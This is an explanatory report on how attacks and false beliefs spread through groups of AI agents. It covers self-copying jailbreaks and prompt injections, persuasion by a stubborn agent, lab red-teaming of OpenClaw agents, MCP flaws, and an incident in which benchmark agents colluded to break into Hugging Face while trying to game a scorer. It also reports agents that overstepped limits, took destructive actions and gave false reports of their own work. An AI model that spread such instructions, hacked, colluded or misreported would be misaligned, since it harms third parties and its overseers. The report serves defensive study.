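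Many of the agents also had unusually powerful tools. An agent with command-line access can do almost anything on a computer, which makes an attack easy to complete and easy to count. Coding agents often have this access, so the malware results are directly relevant to them. The toaster firm's email agent couldn't install malware, but it might send a customer list to the wrong address. For that firm, the data theft rates of 3% to 27% are a better guide than the rates for running code.

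Lupinacci and colleagues left out extra safeguards to measure what the models would do without help. Their agents had short instructions with one general request to work securely. Triedman and colleagues mostly kept the frameworks' default settings, so their results fairly represent what a developer got at the time by installing a framework and changing nothing. A company that required a person to approve each new program would probably see fewer successful attacks but work more slowly.

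The studies differ in how closely their measures of success match real harm. Lupinacci and colleagues checked whether the malware had actually connected to the attacker's machine. Triedman and colleagues had the code-running agent stop and record a success just before it would have run the malicious program, which is still good evidence because the agents had already made every decision that mattered. The tools in *TAMAS* only simulate their effects, and an agent that calls a simulated payment tool might not call a real one. He and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the unwanted text or code appeared in the group's output, so their figures don't show whether anyone would have used the resulting program.

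Small samples make detailed comparisons unreliable. *TAMAS* has ten cases for each attack in each field, or 50 per attack overall. If an attack succeeds in 25 of 50 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Within one field, a single case changes the rate by ten points. Lupinacci and colleagues tested each model with six prompts, which is too few to rank Claude Opus 4 against GPT-4o, although the pattern across 18 models is more informative.

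A larger sample wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a success rate applies only to the attacks tested. Triedman and colleagues ran each combination of system and model 60 times, but used only three kinds of false error. The rates also cover only attacks that start from a single piece of malicious content or a single altered stream of messages, not instructions that make each agent pass them on to the next.

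## How does a malicious instruction or false belief spread through a group of agents?

Some malicious instructions spread by *copying*. They include a command to pass them on, so each agent that obeys sends the same instructions to the next. False beliefs can also spread by *persuasion*, in which one agent keeps arguing for a wrong answer and the others gradually move towards it.

The stranger's comment on the toaster recall would copy itself if it included an instruction for every agent to repeat it in full. A belief can also spread through persuasion. If an attacker configures the web agent to insist that the recall doesn't cover a certain toaster, the other two office agents may come to agree as they discuss it. Samira Abedini of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, explains in idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) that a persuasive agent "neither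 takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions".

In a larger group, a copied malicious instruction has more agents to spread to, but an agent arguing for a false belief faces more agents that hold the right answer.

### The epidemic threshold

Models of disease use a number called *R*, the average number of others that each case infects while almost everybody is still healthy. For a copied instruction, it is roughly

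*R* = agents contacted per round × chance that each one copies the instruction × rounds for which an agent keeps passing it on

*R* is the average number of agents to which each affected agent spreads the instruction. If an agent messages five others a round for four rounds and gets 10% of them to copy the instruction each time, *R* is 2. One affected agent then leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth step adds about a thousand. If *R* is 0.8, each step adds fewer agents than the last, and the instruction reaches an average of five agents before it dies out. The spread can't sustain itself when *R* is below 1, which is called the epidemic threshold.

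An *R* above 1 doesn't guarantee an outbreak, because the first few agents may fail to pass the instruction on. If each agent affects two others on average, with random variation, the spread still dies out about 20% of the time. Growth also slows once much of the group has the instruction, since affected agents increasingly send it to agents that already have it.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) traces the threshold in computing to Kephart and White, who modelled how computer viruses spread. They found that a virus persists only if it spreads between machines fast enough compared with how fast people clean them. The threshold falls towards zero in large networks where a few members have very many links, because a virus easily reaches those members and spreads from them to many others.

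In a chain, each agent passes its work to only one other, so *R* can't exceed 1, but the instruction can still reach the last agent. If each agent copies it 90% of the time, it survives four handoffs 66% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who needs to reach one particular agent. The threshold is therefore useful for predicting outbreaks in large groups, but being below it doesn't mean a small group is safe.

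### Agent Smith

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that agents could infect each other. It reported a jailbreak that spread through a million simulated agents. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something that its safety training would normally prevent. The agents were copies of LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text, and they only chatted with each other.

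In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and sent it to the other with a question. The other answered and added the picture to its own album. The attack used a picture with slight changes, or with changes only around its border. The researchers optimised these changes so that any agent with the picture would choose to send it, whatever the topic, and both agents would then produce a particular harmful text.

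Let *c* be the share of agents that have the picture. Let β be the chance that an agent asking a question passes it to a partner that doesn't have it, and γ the chance that an agent loses it in a given round. The share then changes at a rate of

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term counts new infections. The picture can spread only in pairs where the agent asking has it and the agent answering doesn't, and these make up a share *c*(1 − *c*) of all pairs. The term is divided by two because each pair contains two agents. The second term counts agents that lose the picture.

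When few agents have the picture, each one gives it to about β/2 others per round and keeps it for an average of 1/γ rounds. *R* is therefore β/(2γ), and the picture spreads only if β is more than twice γ. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, *R* is 4, and the share of agents with the picture levels off at 75%, where new infections balance losses. If γ rises to 0.4, the picture dies out no matter how many agents start with it.

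An agent in this simulation "recovers" when the harmful picture drops out of its album, which holds ten pictures and discards the oldest when full. The agent can therefore recover without recognising that anything is wrong. Shrinking the albums to two pictures lowered the share of agents producing the harmful text in round 16 from 78–90% to 44–56%, but the share still reached 90% by about round 23.

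Most of the experiments used 256 agents. The picture started in one agent's album and led 98–99% of the agents to produce the harmful text in round 24. Ordinary written instructions, as text or inside an image, didn't affect any agents. When the researchers made smaller changes to the picture, it sometimes spread widely but the agents that had it stopped producing the exact harmful text, so an agent can carry an attack without acting on it.

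Gu and colleagues introduce the million-agent run as starting from one agent, but explain in their fuller description that they put the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time. Almost all the agents had produced the harmful text before round 32. According to their equation, starting from one agent would have taken at least 14 more rounds, so the shortcut makes little difference to their conclusion.

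The assumption that any agent can meet any other matters more. Agents in a company mostly deal with the same few partners, and once those partners have all received the picture, an agent has no one new to pass it to. The attackers also optimised the picture for the model that all the agents ran on. When half the agents ran on a different model, a picture optimised for both models still reached nearly all of them.

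### Prompt Infection

Two other demonstrations from 2024 used text. In Morris II, the attacker sends an email containing an instruction that copies itself. An AI assistant that retrieves the email leaks data and forwards the instruction to other people's assistants. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested whether such an instruction could also spread between agents within one system.

The tested systems were chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The attacker's text contained a harmful task and an instruction for each agent to pass the text on. For comparison, a second version was designed to influence later agents without being copied from one to the next. The researchers tested 360 combinations of user request and attack for scams, malware links and manipulated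 content, and tested data theft separately.

Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. In that case, malicious instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent, while self-copying instructions succeeded only about 20% less often than when all agents saw everything. When agents saw everything, copying raised the success rate of scams and similar attacks by about 14% with GPT-4o. But for data theft in groups of more than three agents, the version without copying worked about 8% better, perhaps because copying required agents to reproduce a long text while also carrying out their part of the theft.

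GPT-4o was affected more often than the weaker GPT-3.5, which tended to garble the text or do nothing. In their analysis of failed attacks, Lee and Tiwari also report that GPT-4o ignored 66% of copying attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. These figures seem to contradict the first result, but they probably show why attacks failed, not how often. A stronger model may recognise more attacks but also copy more accurately the ones it misses.

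Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one agent that carried a malicious instruction. The instruction reached everyone in 4.7 turns on average in the smallest town and about 10.7 in the largest, so a town with five times as many agents took a little over twice as long. Each agent talks to one partner per turn, so the number affected can at most double each turn. Even if every conversation passed the instruction on, reaching everyone would take at least four turns with ten agents and six with fifty.

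The instruction's spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, chosen partly by a model's rating of their importance. GPT-4o rated the attacker's text 1.9 out of 10 on average, and the spread died out after three turns. When the text also manipulated the rating, it got a 10 and reached the whole town. A low rating shortens the time an agent keeps passing the text on, which brings *R* below the threshold of 1.

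### Newer tests of copying

Later attacks also spread through files. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes an attack that moves between different agent frameworks through files the agents keep from one session to the next, without anyone clicking anything. Files make it easier to exceed the threshold, because an agent that starts a new session with an empty history can pick up the instruction again from them.

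*AgentWorm* (2026) gives an *R* of 21 to 32, far above the threshold, but this estimate comes from a modelled network. The researchers directly tested only relays of up to five handoffs, with ten chains in each condition. Their model assumes that each agent interacts with five others per cycle and that 5% of affected agents are cleaned per cycle. *R* is high mainly because, at that cleaning rate, an agent stays affected for an average of 20 cycles. It affects only 1.05 to 1.6 others in each cycle.

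If somebody cleaned half the affected agents each cycle, *R* would fall to between 2.1 and 3.2. The model then predicts that 37% to 58% of agents would remain affected in the long run. The model assumes that every agent has the same number of active links, so it could be badly wrong for a network of small, separate teams.

A harmful plan could also spread without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent (2026) suggest in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent may accidentally take a forbidden shortcut, which other agents then adopt, though some later correct themselves. They tested the adoption step on 20 tasks by having a modified model produce unfinished harmful work and telling another agent to continue it.

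Across four set-ups, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks where they inherited harmful work. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers openly asked for the same harmful action. An agent that rarely starts harmful work itself may therefore still finish it for another agent.

A score of zero on only 20 tasks is consistent with a true rate as high as 14%, so the experiment can't show how rare accidental harm is. Inherited work may influence an agent more than an ordinary message would, because it arrives as a job already in progress. Wu and colleagues say they did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

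A harmful plan can die out despite a high adoption rate if agents have few contacts. At a 95% adoption rate, it would keep spreading if each affected agent exposed, on average, slightly more than one other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31.2% success rate for 14 kinds of injection in a six-agent system without added defences. If agents passed the plan to one another at that rate, each affected agent would have to expose more than three others for it to keep spreading.

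### How one stubborn agent shifts a group

Persuasion doesn't have the same kind of threshold, because opinions can shift by degrees. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe it with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how people influence each other's opinions. In a simple version, each agent updates its opinion every round:

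new opinion = (1 − *s*) × starting opinion + *s* × average of the current opinions it sees

Here *s* is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with *s* = 0 never changes its mind, and one with *s* = 1 gives no special weight to its starting opinion. The full model also lets agents trust some neighbours more than others and hold on to their current opinions to different degrees.

Let an opinion be the probability that an agent gives to a false answer. Three honest agents start at 0, and a stubborn attacker stays at 1. Everyone sees all four opinions, including their own, and weighs them equally. The honest agents stop moving when they reach an opinion *x* that the update leaves unchanged:

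*x* = *s* × (3*x* + 1)/4, so *x* = *s*/(4 − 3*s*)

The agents settle at 0.2 if *s* is 0.5 and at 0.5 if *s* is 0.8. In the second case, they consider the false answer as likely to be right as wrong, even though three of the four started out certain it was wrong.

When *s* is 0.8, more than half of the total shift comes from honest agents reinforcing each other's movement. The attacker alone moves them to 0.2 in the first round. In the second round, each honest agent also sees that the other two have moved, and the average among the honest agents rises to 0.32. It then passes 0.39 on its way to 0.5.

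Adding honest agents weakens this effect. With nine honest agents and *s* still at 0.8, their opinions settle at about 0.29. But if *s* is 1, nothing pulls the honest agents back to their initial opinions. An attacker that keeps repeating its opinion then eventually brings any number of them to 1, even if they give it little weight.

### How well the model fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues compared the model with discussions among agents running on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. They used 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing the right software tool. One agent in each group received a random wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. After each of ten rounds, every agent rated how likely each option was to be correct.

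The equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated opinions when the researchers fitted them to all the rounds. They accounted for 77% to 97% when the researchers fitted them to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three. The fit was worst for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest of the six language models, whose stated opinions changed more erratically.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model's close fit is less surprising given that opinions usually settled within ten rounds. A simple forecast of no change after the seventh round might also have done well. The prompts also told agents how stubborn and persuasive to be, using traits taken from the model. The agents didn't calculate anything with its equations, but they may have followed them more closely than agents with ordinary instructions would. The results support the model as a description of short discussions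 about multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than long projects.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the language model. The rate measures how often honest agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one on questions that the group got right without an attacker. In groups facing a very stubborn and persuasive attacker, it averaged 9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 49% for Ministral.

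### The attacker's position

An attacker at the centre of a star has an advantage because the outer agents hear from nobody else. The table extends the four-agent example to two kinds of star. Each agent again gives equal weight to every opinion it sees. The last column gives the average success rates that Abedini and colleagues measured in groups of six.

| Attacker's position | Honest agents' average opinion, *s* = 0.5 | Honest agents' average opinion, *s* = 0.8 | Measured attack success |
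|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.33 | 0.67 | 65% |
| All-to-all group | 0.20 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.09 | 0.29 | 24% |

The columns measure different things, but the order is the same in each. A star can therefore be the safest or the most dangerous of these arrangements, depending on which agent the attacker controls. If the toaster firm's agents formed a star, a compromised web agent would be at the edge and would have to convince the orchestrator before it could influence the others. Groups of eight generally resisted better than groups of four, but the attacker at the centre kept most of its advantage.

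In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested six systems in which some agents made mistakes, either accidentally or maliciously. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, where one agent directs others that can also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. This is consistent with the finding that stars are vulnerable at the centre, because the subordinates in these hierarchies can communicate without going through the agent in charge.

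### Why dense links can help or harm

When ten agents can all message each other, a false claim can reach everyone in one step, but so can an objection. In a one-way chain, a later agent that spots the mistake cannot tell the earlier ones. The same links can therefore make a group more vulnerable or more resistant, depending on whether any agent recognises the problem and whether the others listen. The objection also has to come in time, which may be why the attack by He and colleagues worked so well on the last speaker.

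In the Friedkin-Johnsen equations, an agent that holds firmly to a true belief can also limit how far the others move toward a false one. Suppose one of the three honest agents in the example refuses to move from 0. The other two are then influenced by one fixed opinion at 0 and another at 1, and they settle at *s*/(4 − 2*s*). If *s* is 0.8, they settle at 0.33 instead of 0.5. If *s* is 1, they settle at 0.5 instead of adopting the false belief completely.

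If every agent were stubborn, those that started out wrong would ignore good corrections. The honest debates described earlier often improved on the first-round vote because agents changed their minds. Abedini and colleagues instead favour giving less weight to agents with a poor record, though this defence has its own problems. In Huang and colleagues' tests, letting agents challenge each other and adding an agent to inspect messages corrected up to 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents had introduced.

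Corrections from other agents are less useful against a self-copying instruction than against a false argument. An agent that argues for a wrong answer can reconsider when others object, but one that has accepted a self-copying instruction may just repeat it, and any reply that quotes the instruction could pass it on again. Extra links between agents are therefore more likely to be harmful when an attack spreads by copying than when it spreads by persuasion.

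### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test the spread of different things. NetSafe, a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, looked at misinformation and harmful content in groups with different patterns of links. *AgentSafe* (2025) cites NetSafe for its choice to test chains, rings, trees and all-to-all groups of four to ten agents. By its measure, unprotected groups did worse relative to protected ones as agents were added. In Abedini and colleagues' tests, by contrast, larger groups were usually safer, because more honest agents diluted one attacker's opinion. Extra agents may not protect a secret in this way, because it leaks if any agent reveals it.

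Which topology is most dangerous can also depend on the language model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), groups of Qwen3-VL agents arranged in a star completed harmful tasks 37% of the time, while chains and groups with many links did so 20% to 21% of the time. With a Llama model, groups with many links had the highest rate, at 36%, but the other arrangements ranged from 26% to 35%. GPT-5.4 refused nearly every harmful task, so topology made little difference, and its rate was at most 3% in every arrangement.

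These groups were given harmful tasks but had no dishonest agent among them, so the results don't show which structure would best resist one. To find out for a particular system, a developer would have to run the test with the model that system will use, placing a dishonest agent in each position in turn.

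## What has gone wrong in live and deployed systems?

Agents in everyday use keep memories for weeks, get email from strangers and sometimes have unplanned encounters with other agents. Controlled tests leave most of this out. The fullest account of how such agents fail comes from a laboratory deployment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. Security researchers have also disclosed flaws in products that companies already use, usually without evidence that criminals exploited them. Actual harm is much less well documented. In the best-studied case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

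### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) set up the six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to email, chat and a computer's command line. Four shared a server on the chat service Discord and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two shared a second server and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and memory files, and could edit any of those files, including its standing instructions. Each agent also had an owner in charge of it, but other people could write to it.

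The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches. Some involved only one agent and one person. For example, an agent called Ash gave a list of 124 emails to someone who had no right to see them. Others depended on messages between agents, or on an agent's confusion about who was writing to it.

One of these cases began when some agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. A person had actually been keeping the conversation going. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop by telling Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The two agents turned the opening question, about how agents coordinate, into a project to design a coordination protocol. Flux also set up a background job to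 check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

The loop used few tokens, about as many as Kim and colleagues budgeted for a dozen tasks. Ash and Flux were also doing what the researchers had told them to do, since the instruction had no stopping point. Following the same instruction could take far more tokens in a larger group. If three agents each answer every message from the other two, each message gets two replies, and the tenth round of replies contains about a thousand messages.

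During an earlier attempt to cause a loop, Flux read its own messages in a shared channel and thought they came from a second copy of itself. It posted its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash identified the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux recovered after about six minutes. A lone agent with a private history is unlikely to make this mistake, because it has no shared channel where it could read its own messages.

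### False identities and planted rules

Agents that take requests from several people need to verify who is asking. A researcher changed their Discord display name to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash, then asked for privileged actions. Ash refused because the account's permanent ID number hadn't changed with the name. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation in that channel, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

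Storing the owner's ID number in Ash's standing instructions would probably have prevented this on Discord. An agent that also takes requests by email or from another company's agent would need some other proof of identity for each.

Another researcher gained influence over Ash more gradually, by suggesting that they write a "constitution" for the server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, and it sent Flux a manipulative email to get it to do so. The researcher also added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

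Ash then shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the rules meant, without any instruction to do so. This is the first step of the kind of spread described in the previous section. Shapira and colleagues see it as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. That goes a little too far, since the case doesn't show Jarvis obeying the rules.

Agents also gave false reports of their own work. One agent, Ash, claimed to have deleted a secret email that was still in its owner's mailbox. In a group of agents, an orchestrator might pass such a report on as fact, and other agents would then act on it.

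### Agents that refused or warned each other

The researchers also describe attacks that failed. In one, a researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system update on a simulated version of Moltbook, a social network for agents. The update contained disguised instructions for any agent that read it to send out identifying information and spread a false story about data loss. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to post them. It refused again when the researcher put the instructions in an image, and it ignored more than 14 variations of text made to look as if it switched off the agent's safety rules.

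These attacks were easy to recognize, but the constitution looked like a friendly joint project, and its holidays were less suspicious than a direct order to shut down other agents. An agent that reliably refuses hidden code may therefore still accept harmful instructions from someone it has worked with for a while.

In the most encouraging case, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner later reminded them to deal with their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's summary and warned it that the request fitted a pattern of social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information). Mira agreed and said it would stop carrying out such requests from that researcher. Doug could correct Mira because they had made different decisions, even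 though they ran on the same model.

In another test, agreement between the same two agents was less useful. A researcher emailed both of them, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Doug and Mira rejected the story and congratulated each other on catching it. They were right, but they had checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which the email said was stolen. An impostor using that account would have given the same answer. Because both agents relied on the same check, the second agent's agreement added almost no evidence.

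Doug's warning to Mira gave the researchers the idea that an attacker might get agents to spread a false warning about someone. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it about an invented emergency in which a named man was threatening people, and asked it to warn others. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and other people too, and within minutes several people in the lab were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on the real Moltbook, but its account was suspended at the time for an unrelated reason.

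Doug had received the suspicious request, and Mira could compare the warning with its own experience, but the people who got Ash's email had nothing to compare it with. A warning between agents is therefore more useful if it includes what the sender saw as well as what it concluded. An attacker who controls the sender could still invent the evidence.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

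Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and say they did not try to estimate how often failures happen. One success shows that an attack is possible, but to estimate a rate they would also have needed to count the unsuccessful attempts, and they did not record all of them. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found a way.

If twenty people try an attack that works only 5% of the time, at least one will probably succeed, so a published success could come from an attack that usually fails. The refusals don't establish a success rate either, because an agent that rejected one fake update might accept a different one.

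The agents also had more freedom than a careful company would allow, with no restrictions on their tools. OpenClaw was at an early stage and often failed to run scheduled tasks. People started most of the agents' actions, so the two weeks of testing show little about what the agents would have done on their own. The case studies are most useful as a list of things to test before deployment, such as whether an agent recognises its owner in a new channel.

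### Agents in public on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, but only AI agents can join. According to Shapira and colleagues, 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. This figure doesn't show how many of them were active or how many people ran them.

One of Ash's posts there led to a false accusation by another agent. A researcher had asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its entire local email setup, which cut off its access to the account. The email remained on the provider's server. The next day, Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of what had happened, and Ash published a long account on Moltbook that presented the episode as a success.

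A day later, another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The charge of theft was wrong because the person who supplied the password had asked for the deletion, although Ash had acted destructively and without asking its owner. Somebody later removed the accusation. It isn't clear how the accusing agent reached its conclusion, but Ash's own post is the most likely source.

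Ash also posted a report about its first week to both Discord and Moltbook, naming six researchers without their consent. In both incidents, an agent exposed information from a private laboratory to strangers' agents by posting it, without anyone breaking into Moltbook. Deleting such a post may not remove the information, since other agents may have saved it in their memories.

### Flaws in released products

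In October 2026, news sites reported on attacks by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, in which agents passed malicious requests to one another inside an organisation's network. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security company Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government had all acknowledged vulnerabilities connected with MCP over the previous five months. The article later gives the number of organisations as five, not six, and includes technical details only for Google and Rapid7.

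The attacks begin with a minor agent, such as one that translates text or analyses data. These agents often have weak filters or none. The agent passes the malicious text on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because it treats the sender as trusted, as many models did in the peer-trust experiments. This can lead to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to internal systems that the attacker can't reach directly.

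Rapid7's flaw received a severity score of 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. Google's flaw was more serious, with a score of 8. It was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. An attacker could get the toolbox to follow a redirect to an internal address because it didn't check where the redirect led. Google's fix checks addresses against lists of allowed and blocked ranges, and the toolbox now rejects an unsafe base address at startup rather than at the first request. Severity scores reflect how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anybody has used it to cause harm, and Mohiuddin's attacks were demonstrations.

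Mohiuddin calls this kind of attack "protocol pivoting". Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that it is essentially prompt injection, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right that the attack enters through prompt injection, and request forgery is an old problem in web software. The new name is useful mainly because it draws attention to the handoff between agents, which both agents' filters may miss.

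The name also appears in *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint that is probably Mohiuddin's own account. It argues that the designers of MCP, A2A and similar protocols each planned security as if their protocol would be used alone. In one of its scenarios, an agent with MCP access delegates work through A2A, and the receiving agent wrongly assumes that the sender was authorized to request it. In another, an impostor joins through A2A and gains access to MCP tools. The Google flaw fits this idea only loosely, because the missing check was in a single tool. Google could fix it without deciding which agents should trust each other, and the fix works equally well against requests that no agent has relayed.

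Other researchers have found similar weaknesses between the stages of a single workflow. Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own repositories, using settings the companies ship or recommend. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Anthropic's system leaked secrets because one step approved a command that looked safe and a later step published the output by default. In OpenAI's Codex, later stages trusted whatever earlier stages had written in a shared workspace. Google's advisory on its Gemini coding agent has the maximum severity score of 10 and covers a case in which the software didn't enforce a restriction its operator had set.

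Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding new ways to get secrets out. He argues that each fix closed one route and left the underlying handoff unchanged. Meged's company sells automated security testing, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his repeated successes support it. The stages he attacked weren't clearly separate agents but, as with the toaster firm's agents, nobody checked the combined effect of the permitted steps.

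Tools can combine in the same way. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* describes three flaws in a server that gives agents access to code repositories. The security company Cyata found that an attacker could use them together with a second MCP server, which reads and writes files, to run any code. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025, and there was no sign that anybody had exploited them.

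Some vendors try to count malicious components. OX Security examined 542,207 pieces of open-source software between July and October 2026, including MCP servers and "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent can load. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that OX had flagged as suspicious. That is a share of the flagged servers, not of all MCP servers, and it doesn't show how many agents had used the flagged servers or what happened when they did.

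### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a test but affected a real company. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking skills, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had contacted one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

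OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they shared the goal of getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and then moved further into its systems.

The group organised itself quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. About ten hours after the board started, an agent joined and became its main coordinator, though nobody had given it that role. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

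Even while the coordinator was active, though, it sent only about 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents started their own projects and recruited helpers, so the group wasn't a simple hierarchy. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's use of shared equipment. Still, the coordinator complained of duplicated work, and some disagreements turned into conflicts.

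Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might produce information the others could use. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents that were close to running out of budget, and the recruiters sometimes put a lot of pressure on them. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work. They base this on reading the logs, since nobody ran a comparison with a single agent.

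A board made this possible in a group too large for direct conversation to be practical, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. When an agent posted working access details for Hugging Face, others could start using them the same day. Cursor had designed the division of work for its coding agents, but these agents worked out their own and used it to break into another company.

This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, not a failure to coordinate. They warn that collusion could get worse as agents become more capable.

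Most agents that had the chance to join the attack did so. The 700 participants were a little under 60% of all agents that used the board, but that total includes agents that weren't active during the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined. Their logged reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help other agents. This resembles the compliance seen in the peer-trust experiments, but these agents also hoped to benefit from the results, so the high rate doesn't reflect trust alone.

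Activity dropped sharply from July 12. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every main coordinator of the attack that the investigators identified, and the attack had produced little that helped fool the scorer. It is therefore hard to tell how much the group depended on its coordinators.

OpenAI's plan for the test had no links between the agents, so a security review based on that plan would have treated each agent as a separate risk. The earlier advice to draw a system as a graph works only if the graph includes the links that agents could create as well as the ones that developers intended. The toaster firm would have the same problem if it assumed, without testing, that its web agent couldn't reach the customer records.

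Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) goes further, saying that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. One incident at one company can't establish that for the whole industry, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents will stay contained. Axios also reports "thousands" of agents on the board, more than the roughly 1,200 the investigators counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but many of them never used the board.

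The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which shared over a thousand transcripts with them and did not pay them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They used software to sort the messages by topic, so their figures for types of activity are estimates. They studied only agents that had used the board, so their findings don't show how other agents behaved or whether any found the board and didn't use it.

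### How often agents cause real harm

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often groups of agents cause harm in actual use. The attack on Hugging Face is a single incident involving an unusual number of agents working on hacking tasks, so a company with three office agents can't use it to estimate its own risk. The company can't estimate its risk by counting disclosed flaws either, because most of those reports describe possible attacks rather than actual ones.

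Even confirmed incidents can be hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine serious incidents and establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people and whether copies of a model colluded. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Few companies are likely to investigate a misdirected email or a wrongly deleted file this thoroughly, and without full logs they might not find out that a message from another agent caused the error.

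Interpreting a count of incidents would also require knowing how many groups of agents are at work. Ten harmful incidents in a year would be far more alarming among a hundred groups than among a million. Moltbook's 2.6 million registrations don't provide that number, because an agent registered there may never have worked with another agent.

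## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

No tested defence stops every attack on a group of agents, and most slow down or block some legitimate work. A warning in a prompt helps only if the model follows it, and a filter helps only if it detects the attack, but restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when an attacker has fooled the model. In one test, four measures together cut the success rate of prompt injection from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker could keep changing theirs.

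### Warnings in prompts

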